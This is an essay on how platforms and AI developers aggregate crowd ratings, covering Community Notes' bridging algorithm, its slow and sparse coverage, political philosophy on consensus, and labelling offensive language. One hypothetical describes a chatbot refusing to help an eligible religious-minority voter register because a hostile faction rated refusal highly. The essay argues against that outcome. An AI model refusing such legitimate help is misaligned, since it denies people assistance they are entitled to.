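No study has compared all these rules on raters who know which one applies and have a reason to respond to it. An experiment could ask several thousand people to rate a set of statements privately, with nothing at stake, then randomly assign them to groups that each used one rule: majority vote, an average, a product, a minimum or a bridging score. The researchers would explain the rule, pay participants more when their group chose a statement they had privately rated highly, and show the results after each round so that people could learn.

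The researchers could use the private ratings to work out what the group would have chosen under each rule if everyone had been honest, then measure how much worse the actual choices were by those ratings. For factual items with known answers, they would pay for correct group decisions instead and measure the loss of accuracy. They should compare final performance as well as the loss, because a rule that falls from 95% to 85% accuracy is still better than one that falls from 80% to 78%.

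The effect of standing on raters needs a separate test. X could randomly exempt some contributors from the agreement requirement for a few months, while everyone still had the same news, notes and scoring formula. If exempt minority raters kept rating controversial notes while non-exempt minority raters began avoiding them, the requirement would be the likely cause. X could also assign a third group to the consistency score to see whether that changes how they rate.

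## When agreement is the wrong target

Even when every rater is honest, a rule that requires agreement often leaves an item with its default outcome. The Birdwatch team preferred a missing note to a bad one, but the harm from that preference depends on how many notes go missing and which posts they would have corrected.

### Notes that never appear

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the 1.88 million notes in the public record up to March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X had displayed 11.97%, raters had rejected 2.81%, and 85.22% were still undecided.

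Counting posts instead of notes gives a similar result. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cite a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. Posts for which at least five users had requested a note did somewhat better, with 17.1% eventually getting one. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes that pass has broadly declined since May 2024.

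The notes that do appear are usually late. In early 2025, the median displayed note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. Some notes take days, which raises the average to 65.7 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025). *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites research in which posts took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of their reposts, so most of the spread happens before the typical note arrives.

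The need for agreement causes only part of this delay. For notes that passed, the median wait after submission was 4 hours and 47 minutes. Majority vote might have shortened that wait, but would not have made anyone write the notes sooner. Voting seems to matter more on posts that users are already questioning. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. When contributors wrote a note, the first one typically came half an hour after the first request to Grok. Notes that X displayed typically appeared 7.3 hours after that request.

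A displayed note can also disappear if later ratings lower its score. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than notes on other topics.

### Topics and languages that go without

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

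| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which few people of any party defend. X rarely displays notes on posts from divisive accounts. Among posts with a proposed note, it displayed one on 3% of Elon Musk's and on less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. Opponents probably write many weak notes on such accounts' posts, so these figures do not show how many good notes X withheld.

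*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health notes stayed undecided, which is no worse than average. Emergencies are harder because a correction stops being useful within hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, told the Oversight Board that only 10% of the widely shared false claims it sampled during two hurricanes received a visible note, and that these notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a similar finding by the think tank Demos that users could rarely see any notes during the 2024 British riots.

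Coverage also varies by language. Stewart and colleagues found that X displayed 7.8% of English notes, 5.8% of Polish ones and 24.3% of Serbian ones. In 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, it displayed none. Contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages over ten months, although India is among the countries with the most posts on X. X uses more lenient scoring models where it has few contributors, so these gaps are more likely due to a shortage of contributors than to a strict threshold.

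### Caution or failure

A note can stay hidden because it is wrong or unnecessary, because too few people rated it, or because factions disagree about it. The Birdwatch team intended to be cautious and hide wrong notes. Hiding an accurate note for lack of ratings is a failure, but it can happen under any rule that requires a minimum number of votes.

Some posts certainly don't need a note. On about two-thirds of posts with proposed notes, at least one contributor said that no note was needed, typically because the post expressed an opinion. But Razuvayevskaya and colleagues were surprised to find that X displayed a note on 14% of the posts with such an objection and on only 5% of the others. One likely reason is that popular posts attract more objections and more ratings. If so, many notes on less popular posts stay hidden simply because few people have looked at them. The shortage of ratings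 is getting worse. Arora and colleagues report that ratings per note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of notes rose by 59%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that a system built to find cross-party support will, by design, under-moderate polarising content. In the United States, election notes passed less than half as often as notes in general. Election notes may be worse on average, which would explain some of the gap. But 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation reportedly stayed hidden, which suggests that lower quality doesn't explain all of it.

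A platform could measure how many accurate notes stay undecided because they lack ratings and how many because of the agreement requirement. It would draw a random sample of undecided notes, recruit plenty of raters from both factions, and have experts check the notes separately. Accurate notes that then pass had lacked only ratings, and the agreement requirement is hiding the accurate ones that still fail.

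Platforms could avoid some of the delay without giving up on agreement. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, another social network, for claims that Community Notes had corrected on X. They found matching posts for 140 of 340 claims, and 48% of those posts appeared after a suitable note had already passed on X. A platform could reuse those notes without a new vote. But when the researchers automated the matching, about 27% of the English matches they checked were wrong, so a platform would attach many notes to posts they do not fit.

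The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concludes that notes could improve online discussion if they have enough scale, speed and protection from manipulation. It also warns of risks in repressive countries, during some elections and in crises. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, the Board doubted that the design is suited to being a platform's primary defence against misinformation, even in the best circumstances. This criticism is of relying on agreement alone, so platforms could still use it alongside other methods.

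### Agreement and conflict in political philosophy

Better coverage would not settle whether opposing factions should have to agree. Political philosophers have argued over a similar question about laws and constitutions.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same institutions over the long term. He proposed an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group endorses the same political principles for its own reasons. A religious believer may support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls thought this more stable than a truce, which each side would break once it became strong enough to win.

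Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus supports one assumption behind bridging, that opponents' approval is valuable even if their reasons differ. But Rawls sought consensus only on constitutional essentials and basic justice, and only among people willing to cooperate on fair terms. He did not give every faction a veto over every decision, and a group that denied others equal basic liberties could not block those liberties by withholding consent.

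The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for more modest agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that a particular speaker should win. Deciding the case on narrow grounds saves time and lets them work together without giving up their deepest commitments. Similarly, two people who disagree about a war can both approve of a good Community Note, such as one that gives the correct date of a photograph from it. But Sunstein did not think agreement was always good, and accepted that a stable but unjust system should probably become less stable.

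The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to making consensus the goal of politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who holds power at the time, and that presenting it as what all reasonable people accept hides that exclusion and makes it harder to challenge. She also fears that when the main parties converge, voters who want a real alternative will turn to movements based on ethnic or religious hostility. She wants democracy to turn enemies into *adversaries*, who fight for opposing programmes but accept each other's right to do so.

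Mouffe still expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality while disputing what those words mean. Many supporters of bridging also want opponents to argue productively, so her disagreement with them is narrower than it first seems. They can add that X hides only the note, and people can still argue below the post.

Community Notes' switch from its earlier voting rule to bridging gives each side some evidence. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch and found that the algorithm's estimates of their positions became less polarised, but ratings alone cannot show why. A supporter of bridging would welcome this as a sign that contributors had begun writing and rating with opponents in mind. Mouffe could reply that the estimates would also become less polarised if dissenters conformed or avoided divisive posts, as some minority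 raters seem to have done after Twitter began scoring contributors on agreement.

Both positions are too general to settle what a developer should do with a particular label. That depends on what the raters disagree about and who is harmed if they never agree.

### A fact that one faction denies

Suppose a post claims that a county threw out 10,000 valid ballots. The county's records and a court ruling show that it did not, and a note on the post says so. In faction A, 90% of raters find the note helpful, but in faction B only 10% do, because the claim supports B's belief that its candidate won. The midpoint of the two rates is 0.50, so a platform that requires 0.70 hides the note, and B can block the correction of any false claim that suits it by continuing to believe the claim.

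Majority vote does better only if A is larger. If A has 40% of the raters, overall approval is 42% and the note fails again. The average rating has the same weakness. Checking the note against the records does better than any of these rules, because the answer does not depend on how many people believe the claim. But someone has to choose the checkers, who can make mistakes, especially in the first hours after an event.

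A bridging advocate can reply that people in B will dismiss a verdict from experts they distrust. A note that cites a judge appointed by B's party may persuade some of them, and writers have a reason to look for such a source only if they need B's approval. This is a good reason to seek agreement first, but a weaker reason to withhold a correction when the factions don't agree, because people in A and people with no firm view could still learn from it.

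A platform could therefore set a deadline, such as six hours, for a note about a checkable claim to pass. If the note missed the deadline, professional fact-checkers would review the claim and publish their finding under their own name. Their finding would be labeled separately, so that readers could still take a Community Note as a sign of cross-faction support.

### Harm that mainly the targeted group can recognise

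A comment may look friendly to most people but contain a phrase that members of a small ethnic group know as a threat. If they make up 5% of a large pool of raters and a developer draws five raters at random, the panel will have no member of the group 77% of the time, and members will form a majority about once in 900 panels. Majority vote will label the comment harmless, and so will bridging between left and right, which also missed the religious community in the earlier example. The objection barely changes an average, and it affects the egalitarian rule's result only if a member is on the panel.

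*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) argued that developers should not force full agreement on labels for offensive language. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, went further and proposed finding out what the targeted group thinks, because its members suffer most of the harm and are the most likely to have the experience needed to recognise it.

Their system combined two language models. The first predicted how offensive a particular person would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. It used the text, the person's demographic details and their answers to a survey about life online. The training data had five raters per text. The second model predicted which group the text targeted. The system could then estimate how raters from that group would judge the text, without needing a person to choose a jury as Gordon and colleagues' method does.

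Fleisig and colleagues compared the system with a model that did not use information about the raters. The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, 22% lower than the other model's 0.76. On texts that members of the group found at least somewhat offensive, the error was 0.80 rather than 0.96. A version given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted individual ratings about as well as one given full demographic details, so a developer could collect less sensitive information.

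These are improvements in prediction, and the study did not test whether following the group's judgment leads to better moderation. The system also named the targeted groups exactly in only 58% of the 100 texts the researchers checked by hand, and its errors exceeded 1.24 points for transgender raters, who are often targets of online abuse. The researchers recommended using it to find texts that need human review or more ratings from a community, and warned against treating a group as if all its members thought alike.

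Later work strengthened the case for asking such groups directly. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) points out that abusers often disguise insults so they can deny having meant them, which makes it especially risky to discard the judgments of the few raters who recognise them. Munir and colleagues cite research in which raters were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. These raters may recognise more of it, tolerate less, or both. Munir and colleagues also note that developers increasingly ask people to check labels proposed by a model, and that people tend to confirm plausible suggestions, so even a rater who knows the phrase may let a wrong label stand.

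A bridging advocate has a good reply when the problem is missing knowledge. Members of the group can explain the phrase in a note, and other people can then approve the note, having learned something. Deference also lets a group label criticism of itself as harmful, a problem that explanation avoids. Members of a church, for example, might rate an accurate report about abuse by its clergy as an attack on their faith.

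A developer can limit this drawback by deferring to the group on what a phrase means and how people experience it, but not on whether the text should stay up. That decision also depends on other considerations, such as the accuracy and public value of the report on the church. For a coded threat, the developer should normally label the comment according to the group's reading, and can then use a rule against threats to decide what happens to it.

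### A right that should not depend on approval

An eligible voter from an unpopular religious minority asks a chatbot how to register. Most raters in one faction want the chatbot to refuse because they do not think people of that religion should vote. The voter's entitlement does not depend on how anyone rates the answer, but requiring approval from both factions would produce a refusal if refusal is the default. Majority vote can do the same if the hostile faction is large enough, and so can the welfare rules, because they count hostile ratings like any others.

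It is better here to follow a fixed rule of helping any eligible person exercise a legal right to vote, whatever the ratings. Meta already keeps some decisions outside its notes programme. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or interfere with the functioning of political processes.

The drawback is that someone has to write the list of rights. People on both sides of the abortion debate claim that a basic right supports their position, and a company that keeps adding to the list would eventually decide every dispute itself. National law offers some guidance but fails in countries that deny minorities the vote.

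An advocate of bridging can draw on Rawls to argue that rights last longer when people with different outlooks support them. Developers could use cross-faction approval to help choose a short list of general protections, then apply them without a vote in each case. People who would refuse help to a particular voter may still approve of equal voting rights in general. But if a faction rejects even the general principle, the developer has to protect equal voting rights anyway or accept that they depend on approval.

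### Agreed wording that decides nothing

Developers also ask people to approve general principles for a model. Suppose two factions of equal size consider how a chatbot should respond when adults ask about doses of illegal drugs.

| Proposed principle | Approve in A | Approve in B |
|---|---|---|
| "Respect people's freedom and protect them from harm" | 95% | 95% |
| "Give accurate information about doses, with warnings" | 80% | 40% |
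| "Refuse, and suggest a doctor or helpline" | 35% | 75% |

The general principle wins under minimum group approval, the product, the midpoint and total approval, so the problem is not specific to bridging. The principle leaves open whether the chatbot should answer, so an engineer still has to decide, and can now claim 95% support for a decision that nobody approved. Optimising for agreement makes the problem worse by encouraging bland text, but people can also write principles this general without a machine's help.

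Sunstein also recognised this kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstraction but disagree about what it requires. A shared principle can rule out extreme options and give opponents a common vocabulary, and constitutions often rely on broad phrases that later generations interpret. An advocate of bridging can fairly say that agreeing on both freedom and protection is better than agreeing on neither. But such agreement is of little use to a developer who needs a label for tomorrow's training run.

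The developer can test whether a principle affects decisions by asking people from both factions to apply it to the same 50 requests. If members of A would answer most of them and members of B would refuse most of them, as they would have without the principle, it has not narrowed the dispute. The developer should then exclude it and have people choose between specific versions. In the example, information with warnings would win under all four measures, but approval in B would fall from 95% to 40%. The lower figure more accurately reflects how people feel about what the chatbot will do.

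### A question that needs no single answer

A user asks a chatbot to explain a passage of scripture that Catholics and Protestants read differently. Suppose 60% of each group approve of a compromise explanation, while 90% of each approve of one that follows their own tradition. If the chatbot has to give everyone the same text, cross-faction agreement favours the compromise, and majority vote between the two traditional explanations picks the larger group's. Every welfare rule can also only pick the best single text. The mistake is requiring one answer, because letting users choose a tradition would raise approval to 90% in both groups.

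Separate answers also have drawbacks. A developer that guesses a user's religion has to collect or infer sensitive information and will sometimes guess wrong. Users may also never learn how other people read the passage. An advocate of bridging can argue that, over millions of conversations, this leaves people with less in common and less practice at understanding opponents.

That reply is stronger for public questions than for private ones. Voters need shared information about who won an election, and a chatbot that told each faction its candidate had won would mislead one of them. For the passage of scripture, the chatbot could briefly mention both readings and let the user ask for more detail on either. Users would see that another view exists without having to accept an explanation that belongs to neither tradition.

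### A test before choosing agreement

A designer can take a sample of about 200 past items and ask these questions about each one before deciding whether to require agreement.

1. Can people receive different answers without harm to anyone else or to a shared public decision? If so, let them choose.
2. Would a failure to agree deny someone a basic right or expose them to serious harm? If so, apply a fixed rule and publish it.
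3. Can records, measurements or expert checks settle the question? If so, use them when agreement does not arrive in time.
4. Does one group probably know something that other raters will miss? If so, recruit enough of its members, and show their explanation to the others before they rate.
5. Do people from opposing factions apply the proposed wording to the same cases in the same way? If not, make it more specific.
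6. Who benefits if nothing passes? If the default nearly always suits the same faction, change the default or set a deadline after which another rule decides.

Agreement is a reasonable target for the items that remain. One example is a note that adds background to a misleading but technically true post, when the note's wording is specific, a wrong note would cause real damage, and neither faction regularly gains when no note is shown.

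The test could move the dispute to an earlier stage. A member of faction B may deny that court records can settle the claim about ballots, and then the designer's politics could decide how the claim is sorted. To check for this, the designer should have people from each faction sort the same items independently, without seeing the ratings. The test gives some guidance that doesn't depend on the designer's side if these people usually put an item in the same category, but not if they split along faction lines on most contested items.

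Researchers would then need to compare results, which they could do by randomly assigning items to a system that always requires agreement or to one that follows the test, with the measures of success set in advance. For factual claims, they would measure accuracy against records that become available later. For possible threats, they would measure whether a new sample from the targeted group recognises the danger and how often the system removes legitimate criticism. For general principles, they would measure how consistently people apply them. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90% would take about 200 factual items under each system.

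Researchers should also check that their measure of agreement works. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a ranking algorithm that replaced some posts on civic topics with posts that a program scored at least 3 for both groups, but the researchers had not systematically validated the program. If a trial with an unvalidated score finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether agreement was the wrong target or the program failed to detect it.

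The most useful comparison would use the items that the test exempts from the agreement rule. If requiring agreement on those items produced equally accurate labels, missed no more threats and left no more people waiting for a correction, the test's extra questions would only give designers more discretion, and designers should drop the questions.
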